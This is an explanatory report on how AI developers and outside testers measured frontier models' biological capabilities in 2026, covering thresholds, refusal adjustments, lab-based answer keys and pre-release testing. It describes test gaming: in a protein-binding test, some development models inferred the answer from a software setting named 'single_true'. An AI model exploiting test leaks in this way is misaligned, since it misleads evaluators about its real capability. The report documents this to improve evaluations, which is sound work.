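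OpenAI's comparison with other open models quickly went out of date. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added two stronger models that came out during the study. Wallace and colleagues warn that successive releases could each add a little capability and together reach a dangerous level, so developers also need to consider absolute capability. By October 2026, Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, was describing the open models her team had tested as quite comparable to the leading closed ones. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she adds that researchers still rely on "snapshots" because the risk of a whole attack is so hard to test.

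### How OpenAI tested its models in 2026

OpenAI did not describe any comparable biology training for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI tried different prompts and supporting software, and that further fine-tuning might draw out more capability. The omission is easier to defend for a closed model, since attackers can't download its weights, but it still means the scores are lower bounds on what the model can do.

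The card gives an indicative threshold for each biology test. OpenAI also counts refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |

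OpenAI treated Astra as High because three of the four adjusted scores passed their thresholds, with ProtocolQA again the exception. Astra clearly beats the experts on unpublished procedures, so it is strange that it scores below them on well-known ones, and no higher than the median expert of 2025. Perhaps the test measures something that models still do poorly. The grader or the answer key may also reject good answers, which would prevent any model from scoring much higher. Experts could check this by reading a sample of Astra's rejected answers.

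OpenAI is considering retiring TroubleshootingBench because models may be approaching its limit, but the benchmark still appears in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (end of October 2026).

GPT-Rosalind-6 can be used to check the adjustment for refusals. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as Astra, with no further training, but refuses less. On what appears to be the same test of hands-on knowledge, it refused 9.4% of the questions, compared with 29.2% for Astra. It scored 78.3%, or 85.0% with refusals counted as correct. Because it refused less, this range is narrower than Astra's, which ran from 63% to 90%. The 80% threshold falls within both ranges, so the result depends on OpenAI's decision to use the higher score.

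For the more severe "Critical" level, OpenAI has begun to use real laboratory results as the answer key. In one test, the model receives the measured effects of about half of 411 small changes to a well-studied human protein and has to predict the rest. The measurements are unpublished, so the model can't have memorised them, and a program can score the predictions without a judge. Astra explained 40% of the variation, against a threshold of 60% that OpenAI set after consulting 14 outside experts. Evaluators get the ground truth without running a new hazardous experiment. But OpenAI points out that predicting the effect of a given change is easier than designing a useful one.

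A test with a real answer key can still leak information about the answers. In an older test, the model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some versions of the model that OpenAI tested in development worked out that only one did, from a setting name in the test software that contained "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading the models' records and is retiring the test.

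Outside testers have a simpler way to deal with refusals. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied several versions of the model, including an unreleased one without biological safeguards. SecureBio could therefore measure the model's biological knowledge without guessing how it would have answered questions it refused. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no clear jump in biological capability. It had four days between receiving access and delivering its first findings.
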